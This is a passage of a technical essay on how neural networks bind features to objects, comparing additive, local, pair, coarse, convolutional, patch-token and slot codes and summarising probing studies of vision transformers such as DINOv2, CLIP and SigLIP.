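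Whether packing preserves the pairing depends on what the network packs. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write packing as y = Az, where z lists the features, y is the activity of a smaller number of units, and the matrix A has one column of weights per feature. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list from a few measurements, z can be recovered exactly if few of its entries are active at once and A roughly preserves the distances between such lists.

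If z lists single values, such as "square" and "top", even perfect recovery yields only a list of features, without their pairing. If z instead lists the 100 whole objects made from ten shapes and ten positions, the columns of A are the object codes f(s, p). With additive columns, two different scenes of two objects can have the same y. The distance between them is then zero, so the condition fails however many units there are. With random columns, the condition holds with high probability when the number of units is a constant multiple of k ln(n/k), where k is the number of active entries and n is the length of the list. For two objects out of 100, k ln(n/k) is about 8. A random code can therefore keep the pairing with far fewer than 100 units, but its codes for a square at two positions share no structure that a readout could reuse.

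*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) hypothesizes that packing features into shared neurons weakens the binding of attributes to objects in vision-language models. Its example is a neuron that fires for both "red" and "square", which could lead a model to confuse a red circle with a green square. That mistake can occur when there is only one object in the image, so it is a confusion between features, not a binding error. Packing could still cause binding errors indirectly, because interference from other features acts much like noise, and noise makes swapped pairs harder to tell apart when the conjunctive part of the code is small.

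## One unit for each combination

A local code for the four-unit example has separate units for "triangle at the top", "triangle at the bottom", "square at the top" and "square at the bottom". Listing the units in that order, a triangle at the top with a square at the bottom gives

(1,0,0,0) + (0,0,0,1) = (1,0,0,1)

and a triangle at the bottom with a square at the top gives

(0,1,0,0) + (0,0,1,0) = (0,1,1,0)

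The two scenes now have no active unit in common. A reader for "square at the top" needs a connection only from the third unit, and it gives the right answer for all 16 possible sets of objects.

The code keeps the pairing because the wiring fixes it in advance. Greff and colleagues call this static binding, because a unit for "square at the top" ties those two features together permanently. A dynamic scheme would group features afresh for each input, but a network with static binding doesn't have to work out the pairings when it receives a scene. The combination units must, however, take their input from a layer where the two objects still occupy different places. A unit that computed "square and top" from the four feature units would also respond when the square was at the bottom and the other object was at the top, so the network has to form its combinations before it adds the objects'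 representations together.

### The price in units and in learning

With d attributes of V values each, a local code needs V^d units and a disentangled code needs V × d. For four attributes of ten values each, the local code needs 10,000 units and the disentangled code needs 40.

A network with a local code also has to learn about each combination separately. Suppose a later unit signals whether anything is in the top half of the image. With a disentangled code, that unit responds correctly to a new circle immediately, because it reads the existing position units. With a local code, it has connections only from "triangle at the top" and "square at the top". The network needs two new units for the circle, and it must learn from examples which of them means "top".

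The network also learns nothing about a circle at one position from training on a circle at another. With four attributes of ten values each, a new shape needs 1,000 new units in the local code and one in the disentangled code.

The number of training examples needed grows in the same way. If the right answer in a task is a contribution from the shape plus a contribution from the position, a readout of the disentangled code can learn the task from 19 well-chosen objects out of 100, because those determine every contribution. With four attributes, it needs 37 objects out of 10,000. A readout of the local code must be trained on every object, because it has an independent weight for each one.

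That independence is useful when the answer follows no such rule, because a local code can store any table of answers one entry at a time. Suppose the network must respond to a triangle at the top and a square at the bottom, but not to a square at the top or a triangle at the bottom. No weighted sum of the four feature units can produce this response, but a local code needs only two connections.

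Von der Malsburg argues that combinations multiply faster than neurons, and also that a network cannot create a combination unit on demand, though it can immediately activate a new group of existing units. He considers the most pressing question about combination units to be how an organism creates them and gives them their influence over behaviour. New combinations also keep arising, because one object produces different features whenever its position, lighting or angle changes.

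He still gives combination units a role. He thinks it conceivable that the brain binds the features of unfamiliar objects through a slow, flexible process based on the timing of neural signals, and that groupings that prove useful in the long run then "freeze" into faster, less flexible circuits. Combination cells are one of his candidates for those circuits. On that view, local codes suit a limited number of familiar combinations.

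### Do networks develop such units by themselves?

Some networks develop such units when they have to hold several items at once. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and three colleagues trained recurrent networks, in which activity carries over from one step to the next, to remember lists of words. Martin (2021) tried to reproduce the results in the thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, which describes the design in detail.

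Each word can be treated as an object with three attributes (a first consonant, a vowel and a last consonant), each with ten possible values. The networks learned a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words. A network then received a list of one, three, five or seven words, one at a time, and after the last word it had to switch on the output units for all of them, in any order. All the words in a list had to share the 200 hidden units between input and output.

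The researchers counted a unit as local if its response to one word differed from its response to every other word by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the 30-word vocabulary, local units became more common as lists grew longer and as the input codes of different words overlapped more. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a local unit.

The networks had 200 hidden units and 300 words to learn, so there were too few units for each word to have its own, and no word units appeared. Some units responded to a single letter instead. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, those trained on lists of three words had an average of six, and those trained on lists of five or seven had an average of 28.

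The two vocabularies therefore produced different kinds of code. A word unit is a combination unit, but a letter unit stands for one value of one attribute and is shared by a hundred possible words. Letter units alone lose the pairing, as the units for "square" and "top" do. The lists "ban, cot", "bat, con", "bon, cat" and "bot, can" all contain the same six letters in the same places within the word. Any information the networks kept about which letters belonged together must have been in their knowledge of the vocabulary or in other, less selective activity. The networks recalled 95% of three-word lists, 80% of five-word lists and only 20% of seven-word lists, and according to the 2014 paper, the superposition catastrophe still affected them.

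Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, tested what letter units are useful for. They trained networks to repeat lists of words in order, then included words absent from training in the test. Networks trained on lists from a 30-word vocabulary failed almost completely on new words and had no letter units. Networks trained on lists from a 300-word vocabulary did nearly as well on new words as on familiar ones, and they had units for 23 of the 30 letters, by a looser criterion of 0.1. The small vocabulary does not fully explain the failure, because a network trained on the same 30 words one at a time got 81% of new words right.

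The researchers conclude that local codes can support generalisation. But a code made of letter units is distributed and disentangled at the level of words, so their result is better evidence for reusing features than for using one unit per object.

Other evidence makes it doubtful that holding several items at once reliably produces selective units. When Bowers and colleagues removed a single letter unit, the network failed on average on only about a quarter of the words containing that letter, so other units must also have represented it. Martin objects that the 2014 study recorded responses only to single words, so it is unclear whether a unit still represented the same thing later in a list. Martin's own networks did not learn the hardest condition with the published settings. After changing the training method and starting weights, Martin found no units as selective as those in the 2014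 study and no effect of list length, although networks that began with large weights had more selective units from the start. This was not an exact replication because the settings differed, but some networks evidently learn to hold several words without local units.

Networks also develop selective units when they don't have to hold several items at once. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes a network that was shown one photograph of a face at a time and developed units for particular people. A selective unit in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network was solving a binding problem.

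### Units for pairs of values

A smaller code has one unit for each pair of values from different attributes, such as "red triangle", "triangle at the top" and "red at the top". Four attributes form six pairs, and each pair of attributes has 10 × 10 combinations of values, so the code needs 600 units instead of 10,000. Each object activates six of them. A new shape needs 30 new units, one for each value of the other three attributes, and can immediately use the 300 existing units that don't involve shape.

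With two objects, pair units always show which features belong together. If a scene contains a red triangle at the top and a blue square at the bottom, swapping any of their features creates a new pair, such as "blue triangle".

A simple reader can go wrong with only three objects. Suppose a scene contains a red triangle at the top, a blue triangle at the bottom and a blue square at the top. The red triangle switches on the unit for "triangle at the top", the blue triangle switches on "blue triangle", and the blue square switches on "blue at the top". A reader that checks only those three units will report a blue triangle at the top, although the scene has none. If each unit's activity shows how many objects match it, a better reader can avoid this error by using all the units.

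With four objects, no reader can always succeed. If each object has three attributes with two values each, it can be written as three digits. The first digit is 0 for a triangle and 1 for a square, the second is 0 for top and 1 for bottom, and the third is 0 for red and 1 for blue.

| First scene | Second scene |
|---|---|
| 000: red triangle at the top | 111: blue square at the bottom |
| 011: blue triangle at the bottom | 100: red square at the top |
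| 101: blue square at the top | 010: red triangle at the bottom |
| 110: red square at the bottom | 001: blue triangle at the top |

Each scene activates each of the 12 pair units exactly once. The "triangle at the top" unit, for example, responds to the red triangle in the first scene and the blue one in the second. The two scenes have no object in common, but they produce the same activity in the pair units, even if each unit's activity reflects the number of matching objects. With so few attribute values, the pair code also uses more units than a local code, which needs only eight.

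Four is the smallest number of objects for which two different scenes can produce the same pair counts, however many attributes and values there are. If two such scenes share any objects, removing those objects leaves the pair counts equal. The remaining objects differ in at least one attribute, say shape, so that some are triangles and some are squares. Among the triangles, both scenes have the same number of red objects, objects at the top and so on, because their counts for "red triangle" and "triangle at the top" are equal. The two sets of triangles are different, since no shared objects remain, and different sets with equal counts for every single value must contain at least two objects each. Each scene therefore has at least two triangles and, by the same reasoning, at least two squares, for a total of at least four objects.

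The argument extends to larger combinations. If units count the objects that have each combination of k values, they can confuse two scenes only if each scene contains at least 2^k objects. Adding a value to the combination therefore doubles this minimum. The table applies this to four attributes with ten possible values each.

| Units for every combination of | Number of units | Scenes always kept apart |
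|---|---|---|
| 1 value | 40 | 1 object |
| 2 values | 600 | up to 3 objects |
| 3 values | 4,000 | up to 7 objects |
| 4 values (local code) | 10,000 | any number |

The table assumes exact counts and no noise, and a scene with more objects than the limit is usually still unambiguous. The number of values a unit has to combine therefore depends on both the number of objects the network adds together and the number of attributes they have.

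### Units that each cover several combinations

Even fewer units are needed if each one responds to several combinations. Such units are called coarse-coded, and the binding depends on the pattern of activity across many of them. O'Reilly and Busby (2001) argue in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* that the usual objection to combination units wrongly assumes a separate unit for each combination.

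One example has three colours and three shapes. Six units stand for the single values, and a seventh responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. There are 18 possible scenes of two objects that differ in both colour and shape. These form nine pairs, and the two scenes in each pair have the same colours and shapes but combine them differently. The six feature units respond identically to both scenes in a pair, but the seventh is on for exactly one of them. For instance, it is on for a red circle with a green square and off for a red square with a green circle. This code uses seven units, whereas a local code uses nine.

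The seventh unit is enough only for two objects. If a scene has three objects that differ in both attributes, there are six possible pairings, and one on-off unit cannot distinguish six cases. Distinguishing them would require additional coarse units, each covering a different set of combinations.

In *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, Cer and O'Reilly calculate how few units a distributed code could use. For objects with 32 attributes that each take one of 16 values, a local code needs 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, units. Describing four such objects takes 4 × 32 × log₂ 16 = 512 bits, so in principle 512 on-off units could distinguish every scene of four objects. This is a lower bound, and Cer and O'Reilly say that it ignores whether fixed connections could produce such a code. It equals the length of a list that describes the four objects one after another, at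 128 bits each. A network could reach it by giving each object its own 128 units, but a code that adds all four objects together in the same units would need more.

O'Reilly and Busby also tested whether a network learns useful coarse units. Its input was a 4 × 4 grid with eight feature units at each place. Each object was a pair of active features, so there were 28 possible objects, and every input showed two objects in the same row or column. The network had to answer questions such as which object was at a given place, where a given object was, and whether the other object was above, below, left or right of it. All the information passed through 200 hidden units.

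Training used 26 of the 28 objects, which allow 62,400 different inputs. After training on about a quarter of these, the network answered roughly 95% of questions correctly when a familiar object appeared in a place where it had not been during training, compared with roughly 80% after training on about a tenth. On the two objects left out of training, the error rate stopped falling at about 15%. Many hidden units responded to combinations of a few object features, places and relations, while others responded to a place regardless of what was there, or to features regardless of where they were.

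The results depended on the learning method. O'Reilly's own algorithm, Leabra, corrects errors, strengthens connections between units that are active together, and limits how many units can be active at once. Leabra generalised about twice as well as a method that only corrects errors, and another standard method did not learn the task at all.

O'Reilly and Busby's experiment is poor evidence about saving units, although they stress that 200 units encoded more than 62,400 inputs. Those inputs are two-object scenes, and a local code needs only one unit for each object at each place, or 448 for all 28 objects. The input layer already represents every scene unambiguously in 128 units, because its features are specific to a place. The experiment's more useful result is that a learned mixture of combination units and single-feature units can carry the pairing to the output and still handle most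 new cases.

Cer and O'Reilly report a similar result for a task in which a network had to rearrange three items in any of the six possible orders. The network trained on 432 examples, a third of the total, and then made two errors on 138 new ones. Here too, the input represented the items in three separate groups of units. They add that coarse codes take a lot of training to form and so cannot store new information quickly, a role they assign to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

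### Is a hierarchy of combinations enough for recognition?

Some vision researchers, including Riesenhuber and Poggio in their review *Are Cortical Models Really Bound by the “Binding Problem”?* (1999), have argued that recognition needs no special binding mechanism. Riesenhuber and Poggio's model of the visual cortex relies on two operations. Some units compare their input with a template, so they respond to a specific arrangement of simpler features. Others take the maximum over several units with the same template at different places, so their response doesn't depend on position. Riesenhuber (1999) explains that the maximum helps when several objects are present because it ignores irrelevant inputs.

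Suppose a triangle template responds with 0.9 to a triangle in one place and 0.3 to a square elsewhere, which partly matches it. Adding the two responses gives 1.2, so the square changes the signal, but taking their maximum gives 0.9, the same as if the square were absent.

This removes the interference between objects but not the ambiguity of their pairing. If "triangle anywhere" and "square anywhere" are both maxima over the whole image, both are active whichever shape is at the top. The pairing is preserved only if a template combines the features before the maximum discards their positions. Templates for how the strokes meet are enough to tell an L from a T, unlike templates for the separate strokes.

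Overlapping templates can together identify a larger combination. Suppose each unit detects a pair of neighbouring letters anywhere in a text. "Stop" contains the pairs st, to and op, while "pots" contains po, ot and ts, so the units distinguish the two words even though their letters are the same. But overlap doesn't always suffice when the text contains more words. "Ban" and "cat" together contain ba, an, ca and at, and so do "bat" and "can". Units for three letters would distinguish the two sets of words, but covering all the triples would take many more units.

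Mel and Fiser (2000), in *Minimizing Binding Errors Using Learned Conjunctive Features*, treated the choice of combinations as an optimisation problem. They analysed when position-independent combination features can unambiguously identify objects in scenes that contain several. From this they derived an algorithm that builds a code by repeatedly adding the feature most likely to distinguish the objects of interest from the clutter around them. The resulting codes were compact and consisted mostly of combinations of few elements. O'Reilly and Busby point out that this work, which used text as input, did not show that a neural network would learn such features or that the features would generalise to new inputs.

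The case for hierarchies is strong when the objects to recognise are known in advance, training examples are plentiful and few objects fall within the area over which a unit pools. The network then needs only the combinations that distinguish its targets from one another and from likely clutter, which may be a tiny fraction of all combinations. Rolls and Deco (2006) give a reason why the primate visual system may often deal with only a few objects at once. A disproportionately large part of the visual cortex serves the centre of gaze, and competition between neurons favours whatever is there, so other objects interfere less. In their account, neurons that respond to features in the right relative positions are part of the solution to the binding problem.

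The case is much weaker when a task can require any combination. Features chosen to tell triangles from squares may not indicate which shape is red or which is higher, and an unfamiliar object may have no suitable combination unit. Small combinations can also leave a crowded scene ambiguous, as the four-object example shows. O'Reilly and Busby do not consider combination codes entirely sufficient. They add selective attention, which reduces the number of objects the network must keep apart by limiting processing to one at a time.

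## Convolutional feature maps and image tokens

A network can avoid storing a unit for every combination of features by computing the same small set of features at each position in the image. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, work this way, and vision transformers, which have since replaced them in many uses, keep much of this design. Both bind features by position. The features of a small object end up in the same part of the code because they come from the same part of the image.

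### The same filter at every position

A convolutional layer takes a grid of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and a small block of weights known as a filter. It computes its output in four steps:

1. It lays the filter over one window of the grid, for example three pixels by three.
2. It multiplies each number in the window by the weight that lies over it, and adds up the products.
3. It applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative results into zero, and writes the answer in the output cell for that window.
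4. It moves the filter along by one step and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until the filter has covered the whole grid.

In a row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the two 1s form a bright bar. A filter with the weights −1 and 1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, which gives 0, 1, 0, −1. Setting negative results to zero gives 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the left edge of the bar. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 1, 0. The response moves with the bar and is otherwise the same, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one place detects it everywhere.

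A layer usually has many filters, and each produces its own feature map. Each cell of the output grid therefore holds one number from each filter, and this list of numbers is the cell's feature vector. Each position in the list is a channel. The next layer's filters take windows of these vectors as input. A filter that spans 3 × 3 cells and 64 channels has 576 weights, regardless of the grid's size.

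### The two scenes on a two-cell grid

Suppose the grid has only two cells, one for the top of the image and one for the bottom, and the layer has a triangle filter and a square filter.

| Scene | Top cell (triangle, square) | Bottom cell (triangle, square) |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle at the top, square at the bottom | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| Triangle at the bottom, square at the top | (0,1) | (1,0) |

The two scenes that the four-unit code confuses now have different codes, (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,1,0), the same patterns that the local code produces. When shape is the only attribute besides position, the grid is a local code, because the triangle channel of the top cell is a unit for "triangle at the top". However, the convolutional layer learns one triangle detector and uses it in both halves of the image, whereas an ordinary local code has to learn a separate detector for each half.

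The grid and the local code differ in size once objects have another attribute. With ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions, the grid needs ten cells with 20 channels each.

| Code | Units | Cost of an eleventh shape | Pairing is safe when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled | 30 | 1 unit | there is one object |
| Grid of feature vectors | 200 | 1 filter, 10 units | each cell holds one object |
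| Local | 1,000 | 100 units | always |

The grid thus represents position locally and every other feature in a distributed way. A readout for "red triangle at position 3" checks the red and triangle channels of the third cell, which works as long as that cell holds one object. To find a red triangle anywhere, a later layer can use a filter that responds only when both channels are on, apply it to every cell, and take the largest response. The network does not need to store a "red triangle" unit in advance, because it can compute one from the grid.

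### What the grid costs

Repeating every detector at every position makes the code large. Greff and colleagues (2015) considered this reasonable for simple features such as edges, but wasteful for specialised detectors, such as one for dog faces. The copies share weights, so the network learns each detector only once, and the waste is in memory and computation.

Designers usually limit the computation by making the grid coarser in deeper layers, so each cell covers more of the image. Suppose ten small objects each fall in a random cell. The chance that at least two share a cell is about 6% on a 27-by-27 grid and about 63% on a 7-by-7 grid.

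When two objects fall in one cell, the binding problem returns because their features share that cell's channels. This can also happen when the objects are in different cells, because each cell depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field, and these regions overlap and grow with depth. With three-by-three filters, a cell depends on nine pixels after one layer and 25 after two. The separation between objects therefore weakens as the fields grow, and it is weakest for objects that touch or partly cover each other.

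Large objects raise the opposite difficulty. A tall red object that covers both cells of the two-cell grid turns on the red channel in both, and so do two small red objects, one in each cell. Each cell binds its own features correctly, but the code doesn't show whether the two cells belong to the same object. A filter wide enough to cover both cells could respond to the whole object, but it would be a combination unit for that arrangement, which the network would have to learn.

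The code also has no separate units for position. A reader connected directly to all the cells must learn about each position separately, as it would with a local code. In their 2020 survey, Greff and colleagues add that an object may change cells when it moves, which makes it harder to track. They conclude that such codes suit objects that are reasonably well separated and about the size of the receptive field.

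### Averaging the grid

Convolutional networks for classification typically pool the last grid before a final weighted sum. On the two-cell grid, the averages are

½ [(1,0) + (0,1)] = (½, ½)

½ [(0,1) + (1,0)] = (½, ½)

and the two scenes are the same again.

Adding a top channel and a bottom channel to each cell does not help, because the average is then (½, ½, ½, ½) in both scenes, which is half the ambiguous pattern of the four-unit code.

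An average is a sum divided by the number of cells, so the collision condition for summed codes applies to it too, and only a conjunctive part of the cells' vectors can preserve the pairing. For example, a filter that spans both cells can respond to "triangle directly above square" and so distinguish the two original scenes after averaging. A filter for "square at the top" is harder to obtain because the same weights apply at every position, so it needs position channels or an effect of the image's border.

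Averaging also makes counts unreliable, because a large triangle that activates the triangle channel in four cells adds as much to the average as four small triangles that each activate it in one.

How well the averaged grid works therefore depends on which combinations its channels cover. Mel and Fiser derived a formula for recognition with such position-independent combination features. It relates performance to the number of objects to distinguish, the number of features, the complexity of each object and the amount of other material in view. Text features are neither equally common nor independent, and after they corrected the formula for this, it fitted the recognition rates in their simulations well.

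### From cells to patch tokens

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, for example 14 by 14 pixels each. It multiplies the pixels of every patch by the same weights to obtain one vector, the patch's token. This step is a convolution whose filter moves by its own width each time. The network then usually adds a vector that depends on the patch's position. Later layers keep one token per patch, so the tokens still form a grid.

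Attention layers differ from convolutional layers mainly in how cells exchange information. In a convolutional layer, a cell receives input only from its neighbours. In an attention layer, each token computes a matching score with every other token and takes in an average of their vectors, weighted towards those with high scores. A token can therefore collect information from anywhere in the image within a single layer. In principle this addresses the problem of large objects, because tokens at one end of an object can take in information from the other end. It also lets information from distant objects mix, which the limited receptive fields of a convolutional network prevent in early layers.

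A system that uses the network's output can take all the tokens or a single vector. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on vision-language models, one global vector may be enough for coarse classification or for finding images. Separate tokens are usually better for locating objects or answering detailed questions, but they make input sequences longer. For example, SigLIP, a Google image encoder that, like CLIP, learns from images paired with captions, turns a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into 729 tokens of 1,152 numbers each. That is about 840,000 numbers, compared with 1,152 if the tokens are averaged into one vector.

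### How much pairing information the tokens contain

Huang and colleagues measured how much of the pairing this choice affects in DINOv2-Large. For each picture, they randomly chose six of eight colours and six of eight shapes. They then picked 18 of the 36 possible combinations, making sure that every chosen colour and shape appeared, and placed the objects without overlap. Knowing which colours and shapes are present removes only 7.0 of the 39.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects, so a network that registered every feature but no pairing would leave about 33 bits unresolved. The test pictures used sets of colours and shapes that had not occurred together in training, so the probes could not succeed by memory.

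They trained three kinds of probe on the summary token. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the token's units, and a quadratic probe also multiplies pairs of units. The third and most flexible was a network with four hidden layers. For the full set of patch tokens, they used an attention probe, which scores every token for the object in question, averages the tokens, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and applies a quadratic readout. The last column of the table gives I(O; Z | F), the information beyond the features, as a share of the uncertainty that remains once the features are known.

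| Input and probe | Binding information | Share of total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens, attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear probe recovers almost nothing about the pairing beyond what follows from the features. Anyone who tested the summary token only with linear probes would wrongly conclude that it is just a list of features.

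The quadratic probe does much better. A smaller version of it learns one projection for each colour and one for each shape, and each projection turns the token into a short vector. The probe scores "red square" by how well the red vector matches the square vector, and it uses the same red vector to score "red circle". It has a sixth of the parameters of the ordinary quadratic probe and recovers only 2.4 bits less, so the summary token seems to contain a conjunctive part with a regular structure, built from products of colour and shape.

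The 48.5% figure is only a lower bound for the summary token, but Huang and colleagues argue that it is probably close to the true value, because the deep network recovers only 1.5 bits more than the quadratic probe despite having about 46 times as many parameters.

The 92.2% result is consistent with the view that the grid keeps features paired by their location. When the object in question was in the picture, the attention probe almost always gave its highest score to one of that object's patches. The probe first selects a location, then reads the features there. The comparison with the summary token is uneven because the patch tokens together contain hundreds of times as many numbers. The grid also has an advantage because the objects in the pictures never overlapped.

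Huang and colleagues tested overlap in CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects. They lowered the virtual camera so that objects in front hid more of those behind. The share of binding information beyond the features fell steadily, from 58.7% with the highest camera to 45.0% with the lowest. But for this and their other comparisons between datasets, they joined the summary token to the average of the patch tokens. The result therefore shows that occlusion harms pooled codes in DINOv2, but not how much it harms the full grid of patch tokens.

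The same pooled measure gave similar values for CLIP, which scored 47.7% on pictures with seven colours and seven shapes, against 41.8% for DINOv2. Raising CLIP's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased its score to 56.4%. Part of the gain may come from patches being smaller relative to the objects, so that fewer objects share a patch, but on CLEVR the score rose only from 68.1% to 68.5%. On photographs labelled with objects and their attributes, the three models scored between 39.9% and 47.0%. As the number of colours and shapes grew from one to seven each, the share that CLIP captured fell, but far more slowly than the number of possible scenes rose.

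A vision-language model can make binding errors even when a probe can recover the correct bindings from its input patch tokens, because the model may not use that information.

### Swapping features in a crowded image

A stricter test compares images that contain the same features paired differently. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, ran one on SigLIP with the encoder's weights frozen. Each image had one small target, a circle or upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these shared the target's colour and others its shape, but none had a target combination. A probe had to identify the target's colour and shape. Each test image also had edited copies in which the target swapped its colour, its shape or both with another object, which kept the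 total number of each colour and shape the same. The probe scored a point only if it was right about both the original and the edited copy, and guessing would achieve this 2.8% of the time.

| Input to the probe | Both images right |
|---|---|
| Summary vector | 3.2% |
| Average of all patch tokens | 3.5% |
| Tokens selected by learned attention | 93.5% |
| Tokens from the target's known location | 99.3% |

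When the target was alone in the image, every version was at least 99.6% accurate, so the encoder represents the colours and shapes well. The attention probe learned to select the target's patches from the classification task alone, without being given the target's location.

The averaged code's errors look like those of a feature count. Michalkiewicz and colleagues varied the number of decoys of each type from one to three. Accuracy rose by 28.4 points with more objects of the target's shape, and fell by 24.9 points with more objects of the other possible target shape. The probe seems to have relied on which shape was more common in the image. With attention, accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 98.6% regardless of the decoys.

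Michalkiewicz and colleagues offer a calculation that explains why even a code with a conjunctive part can fail here. If an edit changes M of the N patch tokens, and the others stay roughly the same, the average changes by

Δ(average) ≈ (M / N) × (mean change in the M tokens)

The target was 14 pixels wide, about the width of a patch, so it touched at most four of the 729 patches. The average moves by about half a percent of the change in those patches. This shrinking matters because the other objects add their own variation to the same numbers; without them, a decoder could scale the signal back up. Changing only the irrelevant objects moved the averaged code 7 to 15 times as much as changing the target did, by the paper's measure. For the attention probe, the ratio was about 0.3.

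This dilution is a separate problem from binding, and a second version of the task suggests that it accounts for part of the failure. All the objects were black, and the probe had to find the only circle or upright triangle among other shapes, so it did not have to pair a colour with a shape. Using the averaged code, the probe got both images right 58.9% of the time, compared with 93.7% with attention and 25% by guessing. The two versions are hard to compare directly because the target was half the size it had been in the colour task. Still, the average had lost much of the information about a small object even when the task required no pairing.

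The advantage of selecting before averaging also appeared in photographs, although it was smaller. The task was to name the colours of two objects of the same kind in one picture, such as the upper and lower of two animals. A probe without the image got both colours right 2.3% of the time, a probe using the averaged code 4.3%, and the attention probe 17.0%. Even with the object's location supplied, accuracy was only 33.0%, which Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute largely to noisy labels and objects with several colours.

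### Which patches form one object

These experiments concern small objects, whose features fit into a few patches. For a larger object, a network also has to represent that several patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, using photographs of everyday scenes. They trained probes to decide from a pair of patch tokens whether the two patches were part of the same object. Always answering "different" gives an accuracy of 72.6%.

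| Model | How it learns | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | matching different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | predicting image labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

All four are transformers of the same general design, so the large differences between them suggest that the signal comes from the training objective. Quadratic probes again did much better than linear ones. A linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, which fails for the same reason as an additive code. If patches 1 and 2 belong to one object and patches 3 and 4 to another, the scores for the pairs (1,2) and (3,4) add up to the same total as the scores for (1,3) and (2,4), so the probe cannot rate both correct pairs above both incorrect ones.

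The signal in DINOv2-Large peaks about three-quarters of the way through the network and then weakens. Li and colleagues illustrated the change with an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The middle layers increasingly distinguished the individual cars, whereas later layers grouped the red cars. Each patch's position also became harder to decode in the later layers. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to tell similar objects apart and discards it once it is no longer needed.

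An accuracy of 90% can hide a weakness, because two random patches of the same object are usually close together, and a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the result depends on distance. On small objects of two to four patches, the probe linked 97.5% of the pairs that belonged together. On objects of more than 64 patches, it linked 61.6%. The cause is mainly distance and not size as such, since the curves for objects of different sizes nearly coincide. In DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the probability that the probe assigned to "same object" fell with the distance d between the patches approximately as

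P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

On one set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and the floor c was about 0.43. The probability of answering "same" dropped from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart, so the probe was slightly more likely to label the two ends of a large object "different" than "same". Singal notes that some decline is expected because neighbouring patches look alike, and considers the floor more informative.

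The floor seems to reflect the type of object. Probes were 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, and the gap remained after matching the pairs for distance and size. Comparing the tokens' similarity directly, without a trained probe, showed a gap of only about 5 to 6 points. Probes may therefore group two distant patches as one object partly because both look like parts of a car, which helps little when an image contains several cars. Occlusion made no difference once Singal controlled for object size.

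The grouping signal is also harder to use than the probe results suggest. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) tested a method that needs no trained probe. The method links patches with similar features, then cuts the resulting network into object and background. With this method, DINOv2 and DINOv3 did far worse than the original DINO at finding objects in photographs and videos. The paper attributes this to a group of directions that hold most of the variation in the features and so dominate the similarities between patches. Scaling those directions down closed most of the gap, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a trained probe can extract the grouping information from DINOv2.

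Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the network uses the signal. Attention weights in the middle layers correlated modestly with the probe's scores (0.16 and 0.20 in the two reported layers). They then isolated the part of each token that the probe relies on and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. Accuracy at outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2% on a standard overlap measure, and the loss that DINO training minimises rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing each patch's part with the average for its true object raised the outlining score to 37.0%. These changes are consistent with later layers using the grouping, but Li and colleagues do not claim to have established a causal link between binding and performance. Their method assumes that the probe cleanly separates grouping information from a patch's other features. If it does not, shuffling would have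 damaged both.

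## Codes that record which features belong together

A grid of feature vectors binds features by location, which fails when two objects share a cell or one object covers many cells. Other codes keep the shared feature units and also record which features belong together, so the grouping need not depend on where the objects are. Each can distinguish the two scenes that the four-unit code confuses.

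### Slots

A slot is a separate copy of the feature units, reserved for one object. With two slots, the four-unit code grows to eight units. A triangle at the top with a square at the bottom gives (1,0,1,0) in one slot and (0,1,0,1) in the other. A triangle at the bottom with a square at the top gives (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,1,0). The network never adds the two codes together, so it keeps the pairing. A readout can detect "square at the top" by checking, one slot at a time, whether the square and top units are both on. This rule works because each slot holds only one object.

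Swapping the contents of two slots doesn't change the scene they represent. Networks therefore usually apply the same weights to every slot, so a decoder trained on one slot works for all of them. If objects have four attributes with ten possible values each, seven slots need 280 units, while a local code needs 10,000. Adding a new shape takes one more unit per slot.

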